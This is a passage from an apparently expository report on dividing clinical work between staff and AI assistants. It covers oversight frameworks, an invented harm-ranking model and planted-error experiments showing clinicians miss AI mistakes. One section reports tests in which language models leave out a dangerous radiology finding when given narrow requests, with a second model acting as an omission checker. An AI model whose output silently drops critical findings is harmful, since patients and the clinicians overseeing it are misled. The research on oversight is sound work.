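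A reasonable rule would be to protect a step if serious harm is possible and either the record lacks the decisive cue or nobody will check again in time. If the only reason to protect a step is ambiguity or a clinician's need to understand the case later, the hospital has to weigh that reason against the time the step takes.

A study of newborn care offers a precedent for sorting steps this way. *Neonatal nasogastric tube feeding in a low-resource African setting* combined hierarchical task analysis with SHERPA to examine the safety of sharing a nursing task with other people. The study rated each step for the likelihood of error, the risk to the baby and the amount of nursing supervision. At the lowest level of supervision, the nurse supervised only part of the step. Supervision of software can also be graded.

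### Two frameworks for dividing the work

*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) assigns AI a role based mainly on a task's risk and complexity. Simple, low-risk tasks can go to *autonomous* AI. In the middle range, AI is *assistive* and works alongside a person who makes the decisions. Where both risk and complexity are high, the paper recommends *adversarial* AI, which challenges the person's judgement. For instance, a triage nurse would set the urgency level herself, and the software would flag her choice if the vital signs suggested something more urgent. This arrangement is attractive because it keeps her judgement while giving her the benefit of the software's calculation.

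Risk and complexity don't show whether the software has the information a step requires, however. Reading an electrocardiogram and judging how ill a grey, sweating man is can be equally risky and complex, but the software has the whole electrocardiogram and almost none of the signs that make the man worrying. The framework's own evidence suggests that this difference matters. It draws on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people and AI together did somewhat worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people did better alone than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. A hospital would therefore want to know who does better alone at each step, and a nurse who can see something the software can't could reasonably be the better judge.

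The framework is also unclear about intermediate-risk patients. Afroogh and colleagues cite Dai and Singh's work on patient pathways, which found that avoiding AI altogether was sometimes best for these patients because their cases are the most uncertain, but elsewhere they write that nothing justifies leaving people to work entirely without AI. Level 3 patients are at intermediate risk almost by definition, so a triage department would get conflicting advice about a very large group. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that the framework still needs validation in particular fields.

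Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, start from the people doing the overseeing. They separate the *task layer*, where someone uses the AI to do a job, from the *oversight layer*, where someone watches for trouble and steps in. Their template asks an organisation to describe both, including who has authority to act and what could go wrong. One of their worked examples is software that looks for bleeding and signs of stroke on CT scans of the head. It has three levels of oversight:

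| Level | Who oversees | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reporting the scan | The software's flags, compared with the image and the patient's history | Override it, look again, get a second opinion, alert the stroke team |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports | Retrain, restrict or suspend the software |
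| Compliance | Regulators, compliance officers and accreditation bodies | Audits and reports of harm | Demand changes or withdraw approval |

The template is good at exposing gaps in responsibility. When Gaube and colleagues filled it in for a hiring system, they found two official overseers who might each leave a problem to the other. The systemic level is also useful, because a single radiologist can't see that the software has started to miss bleeds on scans from one machine.

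But the template is much less helpful for deciding where the radiologist should focus. It describes her monitoring as continuous, then lists time pressure, interruptions and high workload as constraints on it. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that people are bad at keeping watch for long. A task analysis could narrow down which scans most need her attention. The software does worse on blurred scans and on patients who have had brain surgery, so her own reading matters most on those scans.

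Gaube and colleagues also list what an overseer needs to be effective. The relevant information has to be available, and she has to notice it and interpret it correctly. She also has to be able to intervene, and the intervention has to be practical at that moment. Adam Hart, the emergency nurse who saw the dialysis catheter, had the information and understood it. He lacked the authority to change the treatment, so more time to examine the patient would not have solved his problem.

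### One patient from arrival to handover

The verdicts can differ between steps in one patient's care. Suppose the man with stomach pain waits, sees a doctor and moves to a surgical ward for the night. In the table, *protect* means a clinician makes her own judgement every time, *spot-check* means she checks named items or a sample of outputs, and *delegate* means the output stands unless somebody happens to notice a problem.

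| Step | Assistant's part | Likely error | Available cue | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Copies his details from an identity card into the form | Old address or phone number | He can read the form himself | Delegate |
| Intake | Drafts his history and lists his medicines | Leaves out a blood thinner he started last week | His own answer, his daughter, the box in his bag | Spot-check |
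| Acuity level | Suggests level 3 | Undertriage | Grey skin, sweating, one-word answers | Protect |
| Waiting-room reassessment | Ranks the queue from the last recorded vital signs | Leaves his place unchanged while he gets worse | How he looks now compared with an hour ago | Protect |
| Alert on the ward | Calculates a score and alerts staff above a threshold | Stays silent because his blood pressure is still normal | New confusion, cold hands, a worried relative | Protect |
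| Call for help | Drafts a message and suggests whom to contact | Leaves out the reason for concern, or picks the wrong team | What the nurse saw and what she is afraid of | Protect |
| Handover | Drafts a summary for the next shift | Leaves out an unfinished test or a doubt about the diagnosis | The outgoing nurse's memory, the list of pending tests | Spot-check |

At intake, the nurse could ask every patient about blood thinners and allergies and leave most of the remaining history to the AI's draft, because the doctor will take the history again. The hospital can safely delegate arrival only if the software just copies contact details. If the software also chose which medical record to open, it could attach another patient's allergies to the person arriving, so the hospital would need to analyze that choice as a separate step.

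The dangerous error with the ward alert is that it fails to go off when it should, and responding to alerts can't catch that error. The nurse therefore has to look at the patient at set times, whether or not an alert has gone off.

Calling for help includes choosing the right team, which can be hard. Ede and colleagues found a nurse manager with 38 patients under nine consultants on one shift. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, examined a case in which it was unclear which specialty was responsible for a patient after she was referred to the surgeons. The nurse may also have to call twice. *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting* found that escalating again was more of a problem than detecting the deterioration, so an analysis that ends with the first message leaves out an important step.

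### Ranking the steps by harm and time

The verdicts in the table rest on judgement. A hospital that has to defend them, or has time for only some of them, can estimate how much harm each step passes on to patients:

expected harm passed on = n × e × (1 − d) × h

Here n is the number of cases, e is the share of them in which the assistant makes an error, d is the share of those errors that somebody catches in time, and h is the average harm from an error that nobody catches in time. The formula resembles the risk priority number but uses rates instead of ranks, so a result twice as large means twice as much harm.

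All the numbers in the next table are invented. They describe 1,000 patients who arrive at an emergency department, some of whom later spend a night or more on a ward. One harm point is a minor problem that staff later correct, and 100 points is a death. The last three columns show what extra attention would achieve if the hospital spent the extra minutes on every case at that step.

| Step | n | e | d | h | Harm passed on | Extra minutes per case | d with extra attention | Harm averted per 100 minutes |
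|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acuity level | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 10 | 300 | 2 | 0.7 | 7.5 |
| Waiting-room reassessment | 600 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 15 | 216 | 3 | 0.8 | 9.0 |
| Alert on the ward | 500 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 25 | 150 | 4 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| Handover | 750 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 3 | 90 | 1 | 0.7 | 4.8 |
| Intake | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 2 | 80 | 1 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Call for help | 50 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 20 | 30 | 1 | 0.9 | 40.0 |
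| Arrival | 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

An error rate of 0.05 means 50 errors in 1,000 suggested acuity levels. Staff catch 20, and the other 30 cause 10 points of harm each, or 300 in total. Two extra minutes per patient would raise the share caught from 0.4 to 0.7. Staff would then catch another 15 errors and avert 150 points of harm, for 2,000 extra minutes of work.

The call for help ranks near the bottom for total harm but far above the other steps for harm averted per minute, because n cancels out when we divide harm by time. A rare step causes little harm overall, but protecting it also takes little time, in this case 50 minutes for the whole group. A hospital that looked only at total harm would leave this step out and miss one of the improvements that avert the most harm for the time they take.

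Protecting the four steps marked in the patient's journey would take 5,850 minutes, or almost six minutes per arriving patient, and would avert about half of the total harm. Giving extra attention to every case at the other three steps would take 2,250 more minutes and avert another 9 percent. The ward alert ranks just above handover, at 5.0 against 4.8, but the numbers are invented and the gap is far too small to rank one above the other. The two steps differ more clearly in the chance of catching an error later, because a silent alert at 3 a.m. may have no later check, while the next nurse can still ask about something missing from a summary.

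### When the rates are uncertain

Hospitals will rarely know e and d this precisely. Suppose the true error rate for acuity suggestions could be anywhere from 2 to 10 percent. At 10 percent, the step passes on 600 points and extra attention averts 15 points per 100 minutes, so the step ranks second, behind the call for help. At 2 percent, it passes on 120 points and extra attention averts 3 per 100 minutes, so it ranks sixth, behind intake.

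With these numbers, the decision would change if the error rate for acuity dropped to about 3 percent, because acuity would then rank behind the ward alert and handover. The hospital therefore needs only enough evidence to tell whether the rate is above or below that. If experts reassessed 300 patients and found 15 dangerous errors, the true rate would probably be between 3 and 8 percent, which is just about enough evidence to keep the step protected.

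That assumes the experts know the right answer. Sibilio and colleagues report that estimates of mis-triage range from 14.5 to 33 percent and that researchers have no agreed standard for judging whether a triage level was correct. Some researchers compare the level with expert opinion, and others use later outcomes such as death or admission to intensive care. Using those outcomes misses patients who needed quick treatment for another reason, such as the severe pain of a kidney stone. Sibilio and colleagues aim to develop a better standard through a project in seven Swiss emergency departments, with final results expected in 2029.

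The definition of an error affects h as well as e. If the hospital counts every small disagreement about a level, e goes up but the average harm per error goes down. The hospital must not multiply a high error rate from a study that counted mild errors by the harm from a severe one. The rate will also vary from shift to shift. Nurses interviewed for *Triage Nurses' Perceptions of Patient Safety Errors During Triage* attributed errors to a combination of judgement, workload and the number of patients, so an estimate from quiet mornings won't be accurate for a crowded evening.

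Detection rates can change the ranking just as much. If staff already catch 70 percent of the waiting-room errors, the harm passed on falls from 216 points to 81. Extra attention then averts only 1.5 points per 100 minutes, and the step drops from second place to sixth. If staff at night catch only 10 percent of the cases in which the ward alert stays silent, the harm passed on is 225 points, and that step moves up from third place to second.

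Mistakes about d, the share of errors that checking catches, are most serious where people believe checking works very well. If a hospital assumes its staff catch 95 percent of errors when they really catch 90, it passes on twice as much harm as it expects. Planting errors and counting how many staff catch can help replace such assumptions with measurements.

The two rates also affect each other, because people check reliable software less. If a better version of the triage software cut its error rate from 5 to 2 percent, the step would pass on 120 points if d stayed at 0.4, but 160 if d fell to 0.2 because people checked less.

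### What a task analysis can miss

Analysts disagree about how to rate steps, and the published result may not show how much. In *The application of human reliability analysis to carpal tunnel decompression*, five surgeons carried out the SHERPA analysis together and discussed each difference until they reached a consensus. This produces a single rating but leaves no record of how far apart they started. A hospital could have its analysts rate the steps separately first and keep those ratings, so that it can look more closely at any step that one nurse rates as trivial and another as deadly.

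Two teams can both rate an error's probability "medium" and mean quite different things, because studies define the ratings differently. Those surgeons called an error "very high" in probability if it happened more than once in 50 operations. By that standard, six of the seven steps in the invented example would get the same top rating, so the scale couldn't rank them. The study of newborn care used "low" for errors never known to happen and "high" for those known to happen frequently.

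The 24 extra tasks in the escalation interviews suggest that the written procedure is a poor substitute for watching the work. Observation can leave gaps too, as 30 of the 38 sessions by Ede and colleagues took place on early shifts and only 2 at night. A hospital that based its plans on these sessions would know least about nights, when one nurse covers many beds and the doctor on call may be in another building. It should ask night staff to correct the analysis before relying on it.

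A task analysis also goes out of date. Chignell, Chung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Model Mastery Lifecycle* that the division of work between people and AI has to change as a model improves. They expect the hardest period to be when the model is nearly as good as the experts, because nobody can then be sure who should do what. Their argument would support moving a protected step to spot-checks once the software has proved reliable on the hospital's own patients, as long as the nurse doesn't need her own understanding of the patient's condition afterwards.

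Changes in the workflow can reverse a decision about whether a step needs a clinician. Suppose a hospital only spot-checks the AI's intake drafts because a doctor always takes the history again. Later, to shorten the queue, it lets doctors start from the draft. The software's error rate hasn't changed, but the second check is gone, so a blood thinner missing from a patient's medicine list may now go unnoticed until surgery.

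## Experiments that plant errors in AI advice and drafts

A hospital that ranks clinical steps by the harm they let through needs to know what share of the assistant's errors its staff catch. Its ordinary records seldom show this, but experiments with planted errors can help estimate it.

### Wrong advice on a diagnosis

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written case vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual references. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations. The other half received recommendations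 with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Three physicians graded the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9 percent and the group with faulty advice 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 percent with faulty advice.

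Those averages include the three vignettes where both groups had sound advice. If both groups did equally well on these, the second group scored about 62 percent on the vignettes with errors, 23 points below the control group. The effect on physicians who read the bad advice was probably larger because, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT.

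The trial cannot show whether half-faulty AI advice is better or worse than no advice, because the control group had good advice rather than none. The half-faulty advice helped these physicians slightly if they would have scored 70 percent alone, but harmed them if they would have scored 80 percent. The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues did include scenarios without software, and students did worse with faulty alerts than with no alerts.

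The trial also can't show how much the training helped, because every participant had it. Physicians still made many errors after twenty hours of training, and the same group has since tested a behavioural nudge in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per vignette, far longer than a nurse at a busy triage desk can spend on one suggestion.

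The trial was small, and its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 enrolled participants, six more than the results cover. The exact size of the gap therefore warrants some caution.

Imaging researchers found the same pattern before anyone tested for it with language models. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists of every experience level rated far fewer mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes other work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after researchers told them the system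 was unreliable.

Bad advice from a person may do as much damage as bad advice from an AI. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites a chest X-ray experiment in which physicians given inaccurate advice performed roughly 40 percent worse than those given accurate advice, whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a human colleague. So some of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to a second opinion. The source still matters to a hospital, because an assistant can repeat the same mistake everywhere staff use it, while a mistaken colleague affects only the patients she discusses.

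### Wrong or missing advice in a drafted message

Diagnostic advice is recognizable as advice, but a drafted reply to a patient looks nearly finished, so the doctor's job seems to be editing it.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. The physicians reviewed 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated draft reply, and edited the drafts before "sending" them. Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists: a misspelt medication name, outdated COVID-19 vaccination guidance, missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic ketoacidosis dismissed as a stomach bug.

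Each fault was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected them all. Afterwards, 90 percent said they trusted the drafts and 75 percent thought the drafts were safe to use.

Of the 20 physicians, 35 to 45 percent (at most 9) sent each faulty draft unedited, but at least 13 left the error in. So for each draft, at least 4 physicians made edits and still sent the error. Hospitals that count edits as a sign of careful review would have credited those physicians with checking.

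The clot and the ketoacidosis are mistakes about acuity, although they weren't labelled that way in the task. Suppose a woman writes that her calf has been sore and swollen since a long flight and asks which painkiller she can take. The draft names one and suggests resting the leg, but doesn't ask her to come in today. Sending it also means deciding that she can stay at home, when she may have a clot that could travel to her lungs. At a triage desk, somebody would have had to record that judgement as an acuity level, which a colleague could have questioned, but the message doesn't state it.

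The child's case is similar. In diabetic ketoacidosis, a severe lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. The condition can be fatal and often causes vomiting and stomach pain, so a reply about stomach viruses seems reasonable until the reader asks what else could explain the symptoms. Only 5 of the 20 physicians caught the error.

A task analysis would split "reply to the message" into deciding how soon the patient needs to be seen and then writing the answer. The hospital could protect human attention for the first step and spot-check the second. If it treats the reply as a single clerical task, it may delegate the decision about urgency to the AI without realising it.

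Like the trial in Pakistan, Biro's experiment had no unaided group, so we don't know how many of these physicians would have missed the clot while writing their own replies. We need that number to tell whether drafts make patients safer. Suppose 100 patients write in with symptoms that need attention the same day, and doctors working alone overlook 10 of them. If the drafts miss the urgency in 15 cases and reviewing doctors overlook two-thirds of those errors, 10 patients still get a dangerous reply. Patients are safer with the software if it produces fewer than 15 bad drafts and worse off if it produces more, assuming that doctors don't spoil the good drafts. A high miss rate among reviewers therefore shows that a clinic can't rely on them to make a poor drafting tool safe, but it doesn't settle whether the clinic should use drafts.

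### Drafts and notes in everyday work

Real patient messages give some idea of how often AI drafts need correction. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports a 2026 analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians at a large rural health system. The researchers compared AI-generated replies with clinicians' own. The AI replies were often too long, contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, and did not ask follow-up questions.

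The missing questions are the most worrying fault for judging urgency. One 32-year-old woman who was taking an acid reflux drug wrote that she felt sick all the time. The draft told her that the drug might require some changes to her diet. Her physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant. Nothing in the draft was obviously absurd, but the physician thought the message called for a question rather than an answer. Until the patient replied, nobody could judge how urgent her problem was.

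The Dartmouth study did not plant errors, so it can't show how often physicians would have let such a draft through. It used the clinicians' own replies as the standard, and those can be wrong too. The team was mainly interested in workload. Tim Burdick, a family doctor on the team, said colleagues save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages, but guessed that a draft brings a substantial benefit only if the physician needs to edit less than 30 percent of it. The team has not yet measured how much time doctors spend on editing.

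When the researchers adapted the AI to individual physicians' ways of communicating, accuracy rose by 33 percent and editing fell by 26 percent, which would benefit both patients and doctors. But as with any improvement in automation, drafts that sound just like the doctor may also give her less reason to slow down and check for the occasional bad one.

In everyday use, clinicians seem to accept drafts less readily than Biro's volunteers did. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the audit logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system and found that they used 19.4 percent of the drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80 percent that received no reply, so staff had more to look through. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found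 low uptake in other live pilots, where clinicians edited nearly every draft before sending it.

One explanation is that doctors take more care with real patients. Another is that they discard the drafts they dislike, while the volunteers had to deal with all 18. Either way, the low uptake is mildly reassuring, since a doctor who ignores a draft can't pass on its errors. The near-universal editing is less reassuring than it looks, because many physicians in Biro's experiment edited a draft without changing the dangerous part.

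Drafts can also change what a doctor thinks the patient needs. MHAOnline's *Patients Not Told AI Drafted Messages From Their Doctors* quotes a study in which physicians' replies became more like the AI drafts, and more like each other, when they had assistance. The physicians may have agreed more closely only because they all started from the same text. The researchers suspected that the physicians were adopting the software's assessment rather than using it to phrase their own. They also judged that a minority of the drafts could lead to severe harm or death if sent unedited.

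Researchers have less evidence on how well doctors check AI-drafted notes. The evaluation of ambient scribes that AHRQ cites examined what the scribes wrote, not what remained after the doctor's review. In principle, a doctor checking a note can catch errors more easily than someone answering a message, because she was in the room and can compare the draft with her memory. That memory probably fades by the end of a full clinic. It may also help her notice a symptom the patient never mentioned more than one the scribe left out, because the added symptom looks strange on the page.

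Simulation is useful because researchers know exactly what the patient said. Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, used simulation to study AI scribes in primary care. A simulation can measure oversight as well as the scribe's accuracy if researchers compare the draft with the version the doctor signs.

### Findings the assistant leaves out

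A clinician can sometimes spot a false statement by reading a draft, but to spot an omission she has to know what the draft should have included. Shin tested whether the wording of a request makes such omissions more likely, using 64 invented radiology reports. Each report described a lung nodule (a small lump that may be cancer) and a second, dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Shin gave every report to four language models under each of three instructions, and also used two of them, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge whether the answers mentioned the dangerous finding.

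| Model | "Report all significant findings" | "Provide a detailed work-up of the nodule" | "Report only the nodule" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% |

The last column is not very surprising, since the models followed the instruction. The middle column matters more, because asking for a detailed work-up of a nodule is an ordinary request that doesn't forbid the model from mentioning that the patient may be about to die. Across the four models, 91 percent of the answers contained the work-up, so a doctor who judged them by whether they did what she asked would have been satisfied with nearly all of them.

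Three larger models gave very different results on a subset of 24 reports. GPT-5 left out the dangerous finding in every usable answer to the narrow requests, though only 9 reports were usable for the nodule work-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83 to 96 percent, and in 96 percent even when the instruction prohibited any other finding or safety warning. A hospital therefore can't assume that a larger or more capable model will mention a dangerous finding that nobody asked about. It has to test the model it intends to use on the requests its staff will make, and repeat the test when the vendor replaces the model.

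Doctors are open to the same influence. Shin cites a study in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had melanoma. Human review of the AI's answer to a narrow request is therefore less safe than it sounds, because the doctor who asked about the nodule is also focused on it and may miss the same findings.

A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each narrow report from GPT-4o mini with the original description and looked for critical omissions. It restored the dangerous finding in all 24 cases, and it raised a false alert in 3 of 24 reports that had no dangerous second finding. That is a good result for a small test, but at the same rate a department with 200 such reports a day would have to read about 25 false alerts.

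The reports were artificial, and each one stated the dangerous finding in words, so the models had no image to interpret. Language models also did the grading, and the author only spot-checked it. Shin ran a related test using X-ray images with odd objects pasted onto the lungs instead of real disease, and the models again overlooked more when they had a narrow task. These experiments do not show that the same thing happens when an assistant drafts a reply to a patient, but it plausibly could. For instance, a request to answer a patient's question about a repeat prescription might lead the model to ignore chest tightness that the patient mentioned in passing.

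### Commission and omission compared

The experiments don't clearly show that omissions are the greater danger. In the prescribing study by Lyell and colleagues, the software's false alerts changed the students' behaviour more than its missing alerts did. Omission errors were still more common, because students working without the software already missed about half of the unsafe prescriptions.

Biro's results don't separate the two either. The physicians missed the misspelt drug name and the outdated vaccine advice, both visible on the screen, about as often as the two urgent conditions. With 20 physicians and four drafts, only a very large difference would have been detectable. The categories also overlap in the ketoacidosis draft, because a doctor who sends it both accepts a wrong explanation, the virus, and fails to act on a danger that the draft never mentions.

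Even so, false statements and omissions probably need different safeguards. A clinician can check a false statement against the chart, but an omission leaves her nothing to check, so she first has to ask her own question, such as "what is the worst thing this could be?"

### When a patient or simulated patient is in front of the clinician

Doctors did better in a simulation of intensive care. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Human Safety Net*, gave 38 intensive care doctors AI treatment recommendations, including unsafe drug doses, and tracked their eye movements. Most doctors promptly rejected the unsafe recommendations, and many asked for senior help. They looked more at the unsafe recommendations than at the safe ones, but did not go back to the clinical data to check them. A researcher playing the bedside nurse persuaded a few doctors to accept unsafe advice.

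An intensive care doctor usually has a fairly firm idea of the right dose before she sees any suggestion, so a dangerous number stands out. The physicians answering messages had no such number in mind. This may explain much of the difference between the two experiments, and suggests that a planted-error result from one task is weak evidence about another, even when the reviewers are equally skilled.

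With a real patient, the clinician helps produce the AI's input, a complication that written cases cannot include. In *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025) asked 20 medical students, junior doctors and senior registrars in Copenhagen to scan the same five patients, each with a lump in the thyroid gland. For each patient, the operator rated the lump, chose the best image, ran the AI program S-Detect on it and rated the lump again. The researchers worked out from the ratings whether the operator was in effect recommending a biopsy.

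S-Detect's accuracy averaged 71.3 percent and ranged from 40 to 100 percent depending on who held the probe, even though the patients and machines were the same. Labelling every lump benign would have been 80 percent accurate, because only one of the five patients had cancer. S-Detect identified that cancer in 15 percent of the scans.

The operators' biopsy recommendations were about 70 percent accurate both before and after they saw the program's answer, but they changed 11 of 90 recommendations, 7 from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. These numbers are far too small to show that the program did harm. They illustrate why Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, want studies to record the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, since comparing only the averages would have hidden these changes.

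The program made these mistakes itself rather than showing planted ones. Only one patient had cancer, so the 15 percent describes a single lump. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, no comparable experiment has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions while they scan.

The dependence on the operator carries over best to other work. An assistant that relies on what a clinician enters can repeat the clinician's errors, so the two are not the separate checks people tend to think they are. If a hurried triage nurse records 16 breaths a minute for a man who is taking 28, the software will calculate his risk from the wrong number and suggest a level that agrees with it. The match makes her more confident, even though her judgment and the software's rest on the same error.

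### Novices and experts

Experience gave the radiologists in the mammography experiment some protection against wrong AI suggestions, but far too little. Correct ratings fell from 79.7 percent with correct suggestions to 19.8 percent with wrong ones among inexperienced readers, from 81.3 to 24.8 percent among moderately experienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers. Because the groups performed almost equally well with correct suggestions, a hospital that measured them only when the AI was right could not have told which readers were more likely to notice an error.

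In the ultrasound experiment, the eight students made 7 of the 11 changes after seeing the program's answer, while the nine senior registrars made only 1. The seniors' reluctance to change their answers kept them from being misled, but it also meant that they gained almost nothing from the program, even though their biopsy recommendations were only about 70 percent accurate.

The physicians in Biro's experiment were all qualified and in practice, and presumably all knew the signs of a blood clot. That knowledge could help only if they stopped to form a view of the patient, which the task didn't require. Expertise seems to protect people better when they have already looked at the case themselves than when they start with a fluent answer. If so, having a senior doctor approve drafts will achieve less than you would expect from her seniority.

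### What written cases cannot show

These experiments may make clinicians look less reliable than they are, for two reasons. First, mistakes on written cases harm no one, and physicians may take more care with real patients. The heavy editing in live messaging pilots is consistent with that. Second, written cases remove cues that help clinicians reject bad advice. A child with ketoacidosis who is breathing fast and hard to wake will worry a doctor who is in the room, even if the AI draft is reassuring.

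Other features push the estimates the opposite way. The researchers planted errors in half of the vignettes in Qazi's trial, in 4 of Biro's 18 drafts and in 12 of the 40 mammograms that followed the trust-building set. Assistants in real clinical use should be wrong much less often, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. The high rates keep the number of cases manageable. If only one draft in 100 were faulty, each of Biro's physicians would have had to read about 400 drafts to see four errors.

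The volunteers also used the software for only about an hour. None of them had approved its output every working day for six months, through night shifts and staff shortages, without seeing it fail. The mammography experiment tried to build trust quickly by starting with ten correct suggestions, which may have been a poor substitute for months of use without a visible error.

The experiments indicate that qualified clinicians with training and adequate time can still pass on serious mistakes in AI output, often enough that a hospital should measure what share its own clinicians catch before it relies on their review. The hospital shouldn't simply assume that its doctors will miss two-thirds of errors, as in Biro's study, because some distortions in the experiments raise the miss rate and others lower it.

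### Whether these experiments measure the right thing

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, object to how researchers usually evaluate clinical AI. Most studies measure whether clinicians trusted the tool, accepted its output or performed better on the tool's own task. These measures make sense if the tool's task matches the clinician's, but often it doesn't. For example, a model may predict a patient's risk of death within a year when the doctor has to decide what to do that afternoon.

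A wrong diagnosis from software can be useful if it prompts the doctor, who may not believe it, to order a blood test that reveals the true one. A study that scores only her first answer would count her as misled. Clinicians also accept parts of a recommendation and reject others, which a simple count of acceptances can't capture. A correct suggestion doesn't help if it appears after the doctor has placed the order, even if she agrees with it. Sivaraman and colleagues want to keep measures of trust and reliance, but they want researchers to use them in studies of realistic work and to stop assuming that results for one role, such as a second opinion, apply to another, such as an alert.

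The objection is strongest for deterioration scores. A nurse who sees a high score may go to the patient, find the reason for the fast pulse and arrange to check again in half an hour instead of calling the rapid-response team. She may still agree with the score, and recording her decision as an override would leave out the useful work she did.

This objection is weaker against the message experiment. The software and the doctor had the same task there, because the patient receives the edited draft, and Biro and colleagues judged the doctors by whether the error was still in it. Qazi's trial falls somewhere between the two. The graders gave credit for evidence and sensible next steps, so a physician could miss the right diagnosis and still earn points for ordering the test that would find it. But the vignette ended before any test result came back, so she had no chance to revise her diagnosis.

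## Acuity judgement where triage AI is in use

A triage nurse judges how soon a patient needs a doctor, while a triage tool predicts what will happen to the patient later and converts that prediction into a level. Their tasks seem the same because both produce a number from 1 to 5.

### How predicted risks become a level

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that three US emergency departments introduced between 2021 and 2023. For each new patient, it estimates the probability of critical care (death in hospital or a stay in intensive care), of emergency surgery within 12 hours of the department's decision about where the patient goes next, and of hospital admission. If the probability of critical care or surgery passes a threshold, the tool recommends triage level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability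 of admission.

Suppose a hospital sets the threshold for level 2 at a 10 percent chance of critical care or a 10 percent chance of surgery, and for level 3 at a 20 percent chance of admission. (These numbers are invented.) The tool gives the man with stomach pain a 4 percent chance of critical care, a 6 percent chance of surgery and a 45 percent chance of admission, so it suggests level 3. If the level 2 thresholds were 5 percent, his surgery risk would move him up to level 2, along with many people who turn out to have nothing serious. The right threshold depends partly on how many of these patients the department can see quickly, so the hospital can't choose it from risk data alone.

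The tool uses the patient's age, sex, how they arrived, five vital signs, main complaint and current medical problems. It has no information about whether the patient is grey, sweating or answering in single words. The nurse also sees a short, plain-language explanation of what led to the tool's suggestion, but this is based on the same inputs, so it can't show her that an important sign is missing.

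Some inputs are systematically wrong. Luo and Lu (2026), in *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation*, point out that pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen through the skin, overestimate it in people with darker skin. A breathless Black patient may therefore get a reassuring reading, which the software will use to calculate his risk. A nurse could notice how hard he is breathing, but clinicians don't reliably correct for the device. Luo and Lu cite an analysis of 3.5 million emergency visits in which Black patients received less follow-up than White patients with identical readings.

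The three outcomes also miss some urgent patients, which affects both the tool's training and studies of mis-triage. A woman with dangerously low blood sugar who gets treatment in time and goes home looks low-risk in the data.

### Three departments before and after the tool

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025) compared 174,648 visits in the 180 days before and after each department started using the tool. The table also includes the counts of triage levels that Levin and colleagues report from the same study.

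| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
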